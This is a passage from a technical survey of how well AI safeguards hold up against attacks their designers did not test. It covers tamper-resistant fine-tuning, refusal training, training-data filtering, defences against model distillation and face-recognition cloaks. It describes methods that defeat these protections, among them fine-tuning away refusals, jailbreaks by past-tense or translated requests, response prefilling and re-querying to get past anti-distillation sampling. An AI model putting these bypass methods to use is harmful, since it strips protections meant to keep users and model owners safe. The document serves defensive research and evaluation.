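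The most direct test of transfer in TamperBench used two safeguards, a version of TAR and another called Booster. Hossain and colleagues tuned the safeguards' settings against a weakened attack, with at most 64 steps and 2 percent harmful data. In the best case, Booster on the model Qwen3-8B, tuning reduced harmfulness after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. This low score did not carry over to the full-strength attack, after which harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every safeguard and model they tried.

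Even these tests leave out some threats. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that resisting harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, since people who run a model themselves can tamper with it in other ways.

### A bound for unforeseen attacks

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) offers a theory of when protection should carry over to new attacks. The safeguard it studies is an image classifier, and the attacks are changes to pictures. For each picture *v*, let *S(v)* be the set of altered pictures that the defender trains against, and *T(v)* a larger set that the adversary can use. Let *L*ₛ and *L*ₜ be the classifier's average worst-case losses over these sets. The gap *L*ₜ − *L*ₛ doesn't shrink just because the defender collects more data, and the same is true of the gap between surrogate and target populations.

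To bound that gap, Dai and colleagues split the classifier into a part that computes features *ψ(v)* and a part that turns them into a decision. They define the variation over a set of attacks as the furthest apart that two attacks on the same picture can push its features, averaged over pictures:

$$\mathcal V(\psi,T)=\mathbb E_v\max_{v_1,v_2\in T(v)}\|\psi(v_1)-\psi(v_2)\|.$$

The worst trained attack and the worst unforeseen attack on a picture both belong to *T(v)*, so the features they produce are no further apart than this maximum. If the decision part stretches distances by at most a factor σ, and the loss by at most a factor ρ, then

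$$L_T-L_S\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal V(\psi,T).$$

A defender who doesn't know *T* can't compute the right side. Dai and colleagues therefore look for what they call an expansion function, an increasing function *s* with *s*(0) = 0 and

$$\mathcal V(\psi,T)\le s\big(\mathcal V(\psi,S)\big)$$

for every feature extractor the defender might train. If one exists, reducing variation over the trained attacks also reduces the bound for the unforeseen ones. For example, if the features are a linear function of the pixels and *T* allows changes twice as large as *S*, the variation exactly doubles, so *s(a)* = 2*a*.

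Sometimes no such function exists. Suppose the training attacks alter only the left half of a picture, while the adversary can also alter the right half. A classifier that ignores the left half has zero variation over the training attacks, but the adversary can still change its features a lot by altering the right half. In such cases, low variation over the training attacks doesn't guarantee low variation over the adversary's attacks.

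The theory leads to a regularizer, an extra term in the training objective that penalizes variation over the trained attacks:

$$\min_f\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{v'\in S(v_i)}\ell(f(v'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{v',v''\in S(v_i)}\|\psi(v')-\psi(v'')\|\Big].$$

Dai and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-18 trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs to withstand changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The table shows accuracy in percent. In the last four rows, the adversary can choose between the trained attack and the new ones.

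| Attack | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 72.9 |
| Trained attack | 47.5 | 48.8 |
| Up to 12/255 per pixel | 28.1 | 33.7 |
| Limit on overall change instead | 24.9 | 24.4 |
| Small spatial distortions | 4.4 | 18.6 |
| Any of the attacks tested | 2.5 | 12.6 |

Without the regularizer, the classifier was right nearly half the time under the attack it was trained on, but almost always wrong when the adversary could choose any attack on the list. The regularizer raised accuracy against that adversary about fivefold, though the classifier was still wrong seven times in eight, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by ten percentage points.

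Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be quite loose and that they have not proved that expansion functions exist for neural networks. They plotted variation over smaller and larger sets of attacks for hundreds of trained networks, and all the points fell below a straight line with a fairly small slope. This is encouraging for networks trained in similar ways, but a network trained differently could lie above the line.

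### What the theory predicts for released weights

The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning if harm changes smoothly with the fine-tuned model's outputs. Variation then measures how much those outputs can differ between two attacks. All of TAR's simulated attackers updated every weight, so low variation among them places no limit on what parameter-efficient fine-tuning can do. The theory would therefore have given reason to suspect the weakness that Tamirisa and colleagues found.

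It would have given the same warning about new optimizers, since training used only one. Yet Tamirisa and colleagues mention no similar weakness there. Nor does the theory explain why protection lasted from 64 steps to 500, because no one has shown that an expansion function links short attacks to long ones. It identifies where a developer lacks a guarantee, which is not the same as predicting where the safeguard will fail. (A new optimizer may also simply be a weak attack, so surviving it is not strong evidence of robustness.)

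One could have predicted from the theory that the weakened attack's low score in TamperBench might not carry over to the full-strength version, but not how little protection would remain.

### Sampling from a better population

Language models trained to refuse harmful prompts have a similar problem. A model may resist an elaborate, optimized prompt but comply with the same request in the past tense or in translation. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) attribute this to training sets that cover the distribution of natural language poorly, in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. Training finds strong attacks close to the prompts in the set but misses ordinary prompts unlike any of them.

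Their remedy, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), uses a second language model to generate prompts likely to precede a given harmful response. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 most effective, and trained the protected model to refuse them even under worst-case changes to its numerical representation of the text.

The theoretical support is a bound in total variation. If the loss never exceeds *M* in size, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by at most ε on average over harmful responses, then

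$$|R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{generated}}|\;\le\;2M\varepsilon,$$

where each *R* is the average worst-case loss. This is a restatement of the population gap, with ε as the shift that more samples cannot remove. Nobody knows ε for real prompts, and at ε = 1 the bound is empty, because two losses between −*M* and *M* can never differ by more than 2*M*.

On Llama-3-8B, at least one of five attacks succeeded for 36 percent of harmful behaviours after DAT, compared with 77 percent after the next best method. Nearly all of this advantage comes from one attack, which generates prompts in the same way as DAT's own training data. That attack succeeded 32 percent of the time against DAT and 77 percent against the next best method. The other four each succeeded at most 8 percent of the time against DAT and at most 4 percent against the next best method. The test used a different collection of harmful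 behaviours from training, so DAT generalized to new requests. But the overall comparison doesn't show that it generalizes better to new kinds of attacker.

A smaller experiment is better evidence about sampling. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 most effective generated prompts for each behaviour and another on the 16 least effective, and compared them at equal levels of compliance with harmless requests. The model trained on the most effective prompts resisted the generated-prompt attack 78 percent of the time, and the other model 39 percent. Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46 percent. One surrogate per behaviour from the relevant population therefore protected better than 16 from an irrelevant one, as the distinction between sampling error and population shift would suggest.

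### Smaller models as surrogates

*Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025) separates these two sources of error more cleanly by simulating privacy attacks. One AI agent holds someone's private information, and another tries to extract it through conversation. A language model repeatedly rewrites the attacker's instructions to increase leakage, then the defender's to reduce it. The score, called leak velocity, is 100 percent if the defender reveals everything in its first action, lower if the leak comes later, and zero if it reveals nothing, so it isn't the share of information that leaks.

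The attack in the main experiment scored 42.2 percent against the previous defence. A defence tuned to that attack reduced the score to 7.1 percent. Zhang and Yang then looked for other defences without using this attack, and tested them against it:

| Models used in the search | Leak velocity (%) |
|---|---|
| Same models as the main experiment | 6.6 |
| Smaller model as attacker | 20.7 |
| Smaller model as defender | 23.3 |

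The 6.6 percent result shows that a defence can work against an attack it was never tuned on, if it was tuned on attacks from the same source. With a smaller, cheaper model on either side of the search, the defence still halved leakage but allowed about three times as much as the targeted defence. The theory predicts this pattern of a small loss against new attacks from the same source and a larger loss against attacks from a different source, but not the size of the difference. The evidence is thin because the experiment covers only five scenarios, with one search for each combination of models.

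### A safeguard fitted to no attacker

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have repeatedly undone earlier tamper-resistant safeguards with several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. Its own safeguard uses no simulated attackers. Instead, the team removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the data before training, so that the model would never learn it.

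O'Brien and colleagues filtered training data with a keyword search that flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training data. Another version used a small classifier to restore some harmless documents late in training. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power that training required.

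The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of hazardous text, but did not restore the missing knowledge in filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR because it takes a lot of computation and is delicate to run, so there is no direct comparison between filtering and training on simulated attackers.

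Dai and colleagues' theory suggests why filtering transfers better. Safeguards added after training tend to hide knowledge that is still in the weights, and some fine-tuners may be better than others at uncovering it. If the knowledge was never there, the choice of optimizer or learning rate should matter less, and the result depends mainly on what the fine-tuner can teach the model. Results then vary little among attackers who lack good data, including those the developer did not anticipate.

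By the same argument, we should expect filtering to fail when the adversary supplies the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could answer questions about hazardous biology when given the relevant passage. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but none of their models, including those with both safeguards, withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

A budget of 10,000 steps isn't large either. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data may be the greater obstacle, since a research dataset of relatively harmless biology, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make. But they don't know how the effort needed to assemble such data affects whether an attack succeeds. They also tested fairly small models, using multiple-choice and similar questions, and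 their attacks give only a lower bound on what a better attacker could recover.

Filtering training data seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies. Models trained on data without toxic text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up a tendency such as toxicity or compliance without precise knowledge, whereas technical facts come from a small part of the training data. If so, filtering does little for refusals, the behaviour on which every safeguard in TamperBench failed.

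## What happens to the guarantee when the adversary reacts to the safeguard?

Any adversary who has the safeguard in hand, such as a fine-tuner, can keep trying in private, which weakens a sampling guarantee. If the violation probability is 5 percent, someone who tries 20 independent models has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one that works. To keep that chance to 5 percent, the defender needs a violation probability of about 0.26 percent. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes 1,169 held-out models without a failure, compared with 59 for a violation probability of 5 percent.

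More testing helps against an adversary who guesses a limited number of times, but not against one who studies the safeguard. Suppose only one training recipe in a million defeats the safeguard, but anyone who reads a description of the safeguard can work out which one. The violation probability is one in a million, but the safeguard fails against every competent adversary. Sampling theory assumes that the population of adversary models stays the same whichever safeguard the defender picks. Once adversaries react, that population depends on the safeguard, so models trained before the safeguard existed are not a sample from it.

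### A leader and a follower

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other responds after seeing it. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg used the idea in 1934 to study competing firms. When the defender leads and the adversary follows, the defender's problem is

$$\min_{x\in X}\;\max_{m\in U(x)}\;h(x,m).$$

The uncertainty set *U(x)* now depends on the safeguard, and an ambiguity set can too. In distillation, for example, a rival can train a student only on text that the teacher has released, so changing that text changes which students the rival can produce. The minimax theorem can show that the defender loses nothing by moving first, but it doesn't apply directly here because it assumes that the adversary has the same options whatever the defender does.

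If a defender ignores this dependence and uses a fixed set, the set may include adversaries that the safeguard has ruled out, which makes the robust value too high. It may also omit adversaries that the safeguard has made possible, and then the bound can be false. For instance, if a safeguard makes a model's answers less accurate, customers ask again, so the provider has to allow more queries, and a rival can use the extra queries too.

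The follower in a Stackelberg game pursues its own goal, which may not be to do the most harm. For example, a rival lab distilling a model wants a good student and isn't trying to hurt the teacher's owner. In distillation this difference hardly matters, because the harm the owner wants to prevent is an accurate student.

### Antidistillation sampling

The method of Savani and colleagues, antidistillation sampling (ADS), uses a small "proxy student" as its surrogate. For each token that the teacher might write next, the owner estimates how the proxy's error on a benchmark would change if the proxy took one training step on that token. Let ℓ(θ) be the error of a proxy with weights θ, and η the size of the step. The change is

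$$\Delta(\text{token})=\ell\big(\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\text{token})\big)-\ell(\theta).$$

A positive Δ means that learning the token makes the proxy worse. The owner then samples the next token from

$$\tilde p(\text{token})\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p_T(\text{token})+\lambda\,\Delta(\text{token})\Big),$$

where *p*_T is the teacher's own probability, τ is the sampling temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. Savani and colleagues call the added term a penalty, though it works as a bonus for tokens that harm the proxy. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 80 and 20 percent at τ = 1, and λΔ is higher by ln 2 for the second. The second token's weight doubles relative to the first, and the probabilities become 67 and 33 percent.

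Computed directly, this would take a separate training step and benchmark run for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues avoid that with a bit of calculus. For small steps, Δ/η is the inner product of two gradients, one of the benchmark error and one of the token's log-probability. The order of the two doesn't matter, so the owner can move the proxy once along *g* = ∇ℓ(θ), the direction that increases its error fastest, and see how the probabilities of all tokens change:

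$$\hat\Delta(\text{token})=\frac{\log p_{\theta+\epsilon g}(\text{token})-\log p_\theta(\text{token})}{\epsilon}.$$

In practice, the owner keeps a normal copy of the proxy and a slightly damaged one, and favors tokens that are more likely under the damaged copy than under the normal one. Each new token takes one pass through each copy.

In the main experiment, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the proxy was a Qwen model and the student was a Llama model, so the effect had to transfer between model families. The test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Raising the temperature also makes the teacher's text less useful for training students, but the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20 percent before a student did worse than it would have without distillation. With ADS, the teacher still scored 70 percent at that point. This is a real improvement,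 but customers still lose accuracy, since the undefended teacher scores about 87 percent. The derivation also does not bound the harm from an actual student, which takes many training steps and may have a different architecture from the proxy.

### DOGe

ADS leaves the teacher's weights alone. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, instead retrain the teacher's last layer, which turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token. They describe the problem as a leader-follower game. The owner chooses the layer's weights φ to maximize

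$$A_{\text{teacher}}(\varphi)-\lambda\,A_{\text{student}}\big(\theta^*(\varphi)\big),$$

where *A* stands for accuracy and θ\*(φ) for the weights a student reaches by training on the teacher's text.

Solving this exactly would mean training a new student after every change to the teacher, so Li and colleagues use fixed proxy students. One part of their training objective keeps the teacher's answers correct. The other pushes the teacher's predictions away from the proxies' in the reasoning but not in the final answer. The proxies never train on the altered text, so the method leaves out the student's response, which is what makes the problem a leader-follower game.

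They also state a theorem that students distilled from the altered teacher do much worse. The theorem assumes that if the teacher's text is hard for the proxies to predict, it is also hard for unseen students to learn from, which is what a defender would want a theorem to prove.

The experiments are more encouraging. Across four benchmarks, the teachers' accuracy changed by between −2.4 and +2.1 percentage points, while Llama and Gemma students lost between 8.4 and 39 points, even though the proxies were Qwen models. But the paper describes the students' baseline in two ways, as a student distilled from the ordinary teacher and as a student with no distillation. If the second description is right, distillation made the students worse than before, and a rival who noticed would discard the teacher's text.

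Li and colleagues conclude that one proxy is enough because adding a second changed the results by less than one percentage point. But both proxies came from the Qwen3 family, so the test is weak evidence about more varied proxies. The method also works only within a narrow range of strengths, since roughly tripling the strength brought both the teacher's and the student's scores close to zero.

### A game with two budgets

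Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, give the student a response. The student collects the released text and then decides how much weight each example gets in training. For a given prompt, let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the undefended teacher gives output *y*, π(*y*) the probability that the defended teacher gives it, and *q*(*y*) the share of the student's training that goes to *y*. A number *v*(*y*) measures how much training on *y* helps the student. The game is

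$$\min_{\pi:\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\le\varepsilon}\;\;\max_{q:\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)\le\rho}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[v(y)],$$

with both divergences averaged over prompts. The budget ε limits how far the owner can depart from the original teacher, which protects customers. The budget ρ limits how selective the student can be. A student with ρ = 0 is passive and trains on everything equally.

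The student's set is a KL ball centred on the defended teacher, so it moves whenever the owner changes the safeguard. It has the form of an ambiguity set, but its distributions are over training examples. Each distribution corresponds to a different training procedure, and so to a different adversary model. The ball excludes any text that has no weight at the centre. This is accurate here, because a student who only reweights text can't train on text that the teacher never produced, but the same kind of exclusion is a defect when the centre is a handful of surrogates.

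Against a fixed teacher, the student's best response is an exponential tilt towards valuable outputs:

$$q^*(y)=\frac{\pi(y)\,e^{\eta v(y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi(y)\,e^{\eta v(y)},$$

where η is as large as the budget allows. To see why nothing beats it, take any other *q* within the budget and expand its divergence from *q*\*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_q[v]+\ln Z.$$

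The left side can't be negative, so the student's average value is at most (ρ + ln *Z*)/η, and *q*\* reaches that limit. By the same reasoning, the owner's best response to a passive student tilts the other way, with π\*(*y*) proportional to π₀(*y*)*e*^(−λ*v*(*y*)).

Suppose the undefended teacher gives three outputs with equal probability, and they are worth 0, 0 and 1 to the student. A passive student gets an average value of 0.33. A student with η = ln 4 multiplies the third output's weight by four, so the shares become 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 and the average rises to 0.67. The KL cost is

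$$2\cdot\tfrac16\ln\tfrac12+\tfrac23\ln2=\tfrac13\ln2\approx0.23.$$

If the owner responds with λ = ln 4, the teacher's probabilities become 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, with a KL divergence of 0.13. The table gives the student's average value.

| Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student, ρ = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Defended | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The adaptive student gets slightly more from the defended teacher than the passive student gets from the undefended one, although in a test with a passive student the defence would appear to remove two thirds of the value. The owner could also drop the third output, for a penalty of ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and students could not recover it by reweighting. But the output may be valuable to students because it explains the problem well, in which case customers would lose a good explanation.

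Each tilt takes the other side's choice as given, so the two tilts do not solve the full game. Allouah and colleagues prove that an optimal pair of choices exists. When the student's budget is binding, the owner's optimal choice minimizes the average of ln *Z* over prompts. For a single prompt, this has the same effect as replacing *v* with *e*^(η*v*) in the owner's tilt. An owner who expects reweighting should therefore suppress the most valuable outputs much more heavily than one who expects a passive student.

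ADS fits into this scheme as an owner's tilt in which *v* is the proxy's estimated improvement from one training step. Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the logarithm of how much more likely an output is under the teacher than under the proxy. With a strength γ between 0 and 1, the owner's tilt becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)^{1-\gamma}\,p_{\text{proxy}}(y)^{\gamma}.$$

Product-of-Experts (PoE) steers the teacher away from text that the proxy would have been unlikely to generate, and it needs only one pass through the proxy for each token.

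### How much an adaptive student recovers

Allouah and colleagues tested both defences with the same three models that Savani and colleagues used. Their adaptive student compares each training example's gradient with the gradient that would improve the student's performance on a held-out set of problems, and gives exponentially more weight to examples whose gradients point the same way. It makes no extra queries and doesn't rewrite any examples. Accuracies are in percent, and MATH is a set of harder, competition-style problems.

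| Benchmark | Defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.2 | 57 | 56.7 | 1.0× |
| GSM8K | ADS | 82.1 | 34 | 51.5 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | PoE | 81.6 | 39 | 49.5 | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1.0× |
| MATH | ADS | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.9× |
| MATH | PoE | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.3× |

The adaptive student's accuracy against ADS was roughly 50 percent higher than the passive student's on both benchmarks. Against PoE, it was 26 percent higher on GSM8K and 44 percent higher on MATH. On GSM8K, ADS looks clearly stronger than PoE in the passive test but not in the adaptive one. ADS also takes nearly twice as long to run as PoE.

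On GSM8K, ADS lowered the passive student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only 5, about as much as it lowered the teacher's. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) argue in *ADS-C* that a defence that harms the teacher about as much as the adaptive student is no better than deploying a worse model. The trade-off was better on MATH, where the adaptive student lost about 2 points and the teacher less than 1, but a 2-point loss is unlikely to deter an adversary.

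The adaptive student gains from more than discarding corrupted text. In a separate run on GSM8K, Allouah and colleagues removed examples with stray characters from other scripts or long strings of one repeated token. This raised the passive student's accuracy against ADS by 2.6 points, but the adaptive student, trained on the unfiltered text, still scored 15.7 points higher. Reweighting is also about the mildest reaction available to a real rival, who could query the teacher again or repair the text, so the adaptive figures are lower bounds on the harm a rival could do.

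The choice of proxy in ADS also affects customers. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with a 1.5-billion-parameter one from the same family and kept λ the same, the teacher's accuracy fell to 21 percent. Reducing λ to about half its original value restored the accuracy.

A safeguard can also make the teacher's output less useful to customers without lowering its accuracy. Another team's method, which rewrites the teacher's reasoning afterwards, reportedly cut a student's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.7 to 8.6 percent while the teacher's rose slightly. Allouah and colleagues found that the median length of the rewritten reasoning had fallen from 240 words to 2. Reasoning that short teaches a student little, but it also gives little help to a customer who wants to check the answer.

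### A worst case over training procedures

Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, allow for reactions beyond reweighting. In terms of harm, their problem is

$$\min_{D\in B}\;\max_{A\in F}\;h(D,A),$$

where *D* is the released text, *B* is the set of texts the owner finds acceptable, and *A* is any procedure in a set *F* that turns text into a trained student. The procedure covers everything the rival does with the text, including filtering it, and the choice of architecture.

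The set of procedures a rival might use is much harder to describe than a set of models. A defender can list face recognizers and test each one, but can't list every procedure, because a rival can always add another step, such as having a second model tidy up the reasoning. A procedure is also a rule for handling any text, so two procedures can produce the same student from one text and very different students from another. For example, a filter for repeated words leaves clean text unchanged but greatly changes text from ADS. The defender therefore can't work out how similar two procedures are before choosing a safeguard, and test results for one safeguard may not apply to the next.

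The defender also cannot be safe by putting every procedure into *F*. Mathematically, *F* would then include a function that ignores the text and returns an excellent model. Every safeguard would have the same worst-case harm, so the defender would have no basis for choosing among them. *F* therefore has to exclude procedures that need the capability the rival is trying to copy, and it is not obvious how to state that as a mathematical condition.

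Hartman and colleagues do not compute this worst case. They use the formulation to show that ADS and DOGe both assume a rival who trains on whatever text arrives. They mainly object that a rival who can recognise spoiled text will discard it or ask again. At one setting of ADS on MATH, 41 percent of tokens belonged to pointless repetitions. Mostly because of these loops, 60 percent of the teacher's answers were degenerate, compared with 1 percent without a defence. They therefore want *B* to exclude text that is easy to detect.

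Their own defence, TARS, deletes sentences after the teacher has finished generating text. It targets "thought anchors", sentences that the rest of the reasoning depends on heavily, and finds them by measuring which earlier sentences the teacher repeatedly attends to. It removes up to *k* sentences, starting with expressions of doubt, then plans, then self-checks. It doesn't change the final answer, so the teacher's accuracy stays the same. TARS needs no proxy student, but it assumes that students learn from the same sentences the teacher relies on.

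Hartman and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the shortened text can diverge from genuine text. Suppose each token depends only on the previous *m* tokens, and every token always has a probability of at least *c*. Then *k* separate deletions, at positions fixed in advance, produce a KL divergence of at most

$$k\,m\,\ln(1/c).$$

The bound is too loose to show that the deletions are hard to detect. With *k* = 10, *m* = 100 and *c* = 0.001, it is about 6,900. A divergence of only 5 is compatible with a detector that catches all the shortened text and wrongly flags 0.7 percent of normal text. (When the deletions depend on the text, as they do in TARS, the bound has a further term that makes it larger.)

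In the experiments, TARS lowered students' accuracy on several sets of mathematics problems but had no effect on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its text stayed closer to the original in wording and meaning than ADS text did. But a language model used as a detector assigned the TARS text a lower probability, so TARS isn't harder to detect by that measure.

Hartman and colleagues then simulated a rival who asks each MATH question four times and keeps the response that looks most useful. The best such attack raised the student's accuracy from 7.9 to 11.0 percent against ADS, and left it at about 11.9 percent against TARS. They see this as evidence that TARS is robust and ADS fragile. But the student's highest accuracy was still about one point lower against ADS, which makes ADS the stronger defence by that measure. The attack gained little against TARS partly because TARS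 had reduced the student's accuracy less to begin with. TARS is better for customers, since ADS cut the teacher's accuracy on the training problems from 56 to 37 percent. The comparison used one student model and one training run per condition.

### Verdicts that depend on the threat model

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same defence passes or fails depending on what the test lets the rival do. The paper describes a rival by the number of queries it can make, the number of distinct questions it has, and the interface features it can use. Earlier tests had nearly always assumed that the rival asks each question once and trains on whatever answer it gets.

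They varied these assumptions for ADS on GSM8K, using 5,231 questions and settings at which the teacher was still at least 70 percent accurate. In the original test, students did better without ADS text at the stronger settings. Deleting the repeated passages, which takes no extra queries, was enough to make the text useful again at every setting. Asking again when an answer was wrong, with a total of two queries per question, almost fully restored the student's accuracy at the three weakest settings.

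The interface also mattered, because some providers let users write the beginning of the model's response. Starting every response with the word "First" raised the student's accuracy by about another 5 points, and with enough queries the student recovered almost completely at every setting. According to Libon and colleagues, DeepSeek offers this feature, while Anthropic removed it from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards. A provider who relied on the original test of ADS could therefore lose most of the protection through a feature unrelated to distillation.

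Under their suggested rule, the number of queries the adversary can make depends on the safeguard. A customer who gets a wrong answer will ask again, so the rival should get as many queries per question as a customer needs on average to get a correct answer. If every question had a 70 percent chance of a correct answer each time, that would be about 1.4 queries. The real average is higher because a few hard questions take many attempts. A stronger setting of λ makes the teacher less accurate, so the rival gets more queries. With this budget, the student recovered almost completely at the stronger settings.

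An adversary may also react by using less of what the provider releases. Ullah and Khojasteh adapt ADS to image classifiers that return a probability for every label. Their version alters the probabilities but provably never changes which label comes first, so customers who want only the top label are unaffected. Training on the altered probabilities lowered students' accuracy by 17.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 29.6 on CIFAR-10. But a rival can train on the top labels alone, and students that did so were 17.1 and 29.7 points more accurate than those trained on the altered probabilities. These figures imply that a rival who switches to labels ends up about 0.3 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, and no less accurate on CIFAR-10, than one who trains on unaltered probabilities.

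The rival can also keep training its model after distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that further training can erase the protection that tests measure right after distillation.

### Is it enough to raise the adversary's costs?

Defenders can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to stop every adversary to be worth having. If an attempt costs $10,000 and succeeds 5 percent of the time, a success costs $200,000 on average. A rival who could build an equally good model for $150,000 without the teacher would do that instead. Libon and colleagues similarly advise setting the rival's budgets by its next-best alternative, such as training a comparable model from scratch. Delaying a rival can also be valuable, since a copy of last year's model is worth less than a copy of this year's.

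This argument is sound, but the defender still has to find the worst case. Deterrence depends on the minimum resources a rival needs for a successful attack, and the defender knows only the minimum among attacks that have been found. The true minimum may be lower but can't be higher, just as the true worst-case harm may be greater than the harm a search has found.

The known attacks on ADS cost little. Deleting repetitions and adding one word to each response take no extra queries, and asking each question twice only doubles a small bill. Real rivals can make far more queries than that. Ullah and Khojasteh cite a campaign disclosed by Anthropic that collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, about 3,000 times the number of questions in the tests by Libon and colleagues. A provider who applied ADS to all its traffic would take about three times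 as long to generate every customer's answer. PoE is easier to justify on these grounds, but only if lowering an adaptive student's score by a few points is worth the loss of accuracy and 60 percent more generation time.

The argument from cost is also stronger for distillation than for released weights, because a rival has to collect new text for each new version of a commercial model, while one person who successfully fine-tunes released weights can share the resulting model with everyone.

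## Does a guarantee reach models that do not exist yet?

Sampling bounds assume that the adversary model comes from the same population as the surrogates, so that each of these models is equally likely to have been drawn last. The assumption fails for future models, because a model released in 2028 cannot appear in a sample taken in 2026, and its developers will have techniques and data that today's developers lack.

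New models also add to the old ones without replacing them. Someone who scraped a picture in 2020 can try every recognizer released since. If *U*ₜ is the set of models available in year *t*, each year's set contains the one before, so the robust value of a fixed safeguard,

$$V_t(x)=\max_{m\in U_t}h(x,m),$$

can rise over the years but never fall. How much this matters depends on how long the protected thing stays valuable. A face stays recognizable for decades, while the output of a commercial language model loses much of its value when a better model appears.

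### Safeguards that the defender can change

Unlike people who have posted pictures or developers who have released weights, the owner of a language model can still change its safeguard. For defenders in this position, adjustable (or two-stage) robust optimization splits the decision in two. The defender chooses *x* now and *y* after learning something about the adversary model:

$$\min_{x}\;\max_{m\in U}\;\min_{y}\;h(x,y,m).$$

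The value is never higher than it would be if the defender had to fix both *x* and *y* in advance. In the invented table, the worst harm from A, B and C falls from 30 to 5 if the defender can see the model before picking a safeguard.

In practice the defender switches late. Suppose half the period that matters has passed before the defender identifies the model and switches. Starting with Q then gives an average harm of at most 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 5 = 17.5, while starting with P or S gives up to 27.5. Q is therefore the opening choice with the lowest worst-case harm, even though the defender always switches from it to P against A or B and to S against C.

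Switching safeguards helps little if none of the available ones works. Against model D, the best of the three still allows harm of 35. The defender also has to notice that something has changed.

Papers on image protection sometimes do not clearly distinguish between updating a method and updating a picture. *BlurGuard* (2025) built new protections against Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, and they beat rival methods on nearly every measure. This result is encouraging for pictures that have not been posted yet, but it does not show that a picture protected against an older model is safe from a newer one.

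### Face cloaks and the missing second move

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues published the founding study of this problem in 2021. They tested two versions of Fawkes and a similar tool called LowKey on over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, they cloaked all the pictures of one celebrity that the scraper would collect, then tested whether the recognizer could name that person in ordinary photographs. Results were averaged over 20 celebrities. The cloaks worked fairly well against WebFace, a standard recognizer, which misidentified cloaked users 55 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for unprotected users.

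An adaptive trainer removed this protection completely. The tools were public, so the trainer could cloak other people's pictures and teach a recognizer to treat cloaked and ordinary pictures alike. The recognizer then made no more errors on cloaked users than on the average user. A separate detector identified cloaked pictures with 99.8 percent precision and recall, so using a cloak could attract attention.

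A trainer who knew nothing about the cloaks could get around them by switching to another recognizer. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised errors only on its own surrogate. Version 1.0, from April 2021, caused errors on every picture on its surrogate and also worked against several older recognizers, but it failed against MagFace, released in March 2021. LowKey worked against MagFace but not against a recognizer the researchers built from OpenAI's CLIP, which had an error rate of only 16 percent on cloaked users.

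These dates weaken the face experiments as evidence about later models. The original Fawkes also failed against older recognizers. Fawkes 1.0 came out a month after the model that defeated it, and LowKey and CLIP both date from January 2021. LowKey against MagFace is the only clear case in which a cloak was tested against a later recognizer it had a chance of defeating, and the cloak worked. So these experiments mainly show that cloaks fail against unfamiliar models, whether old or new.

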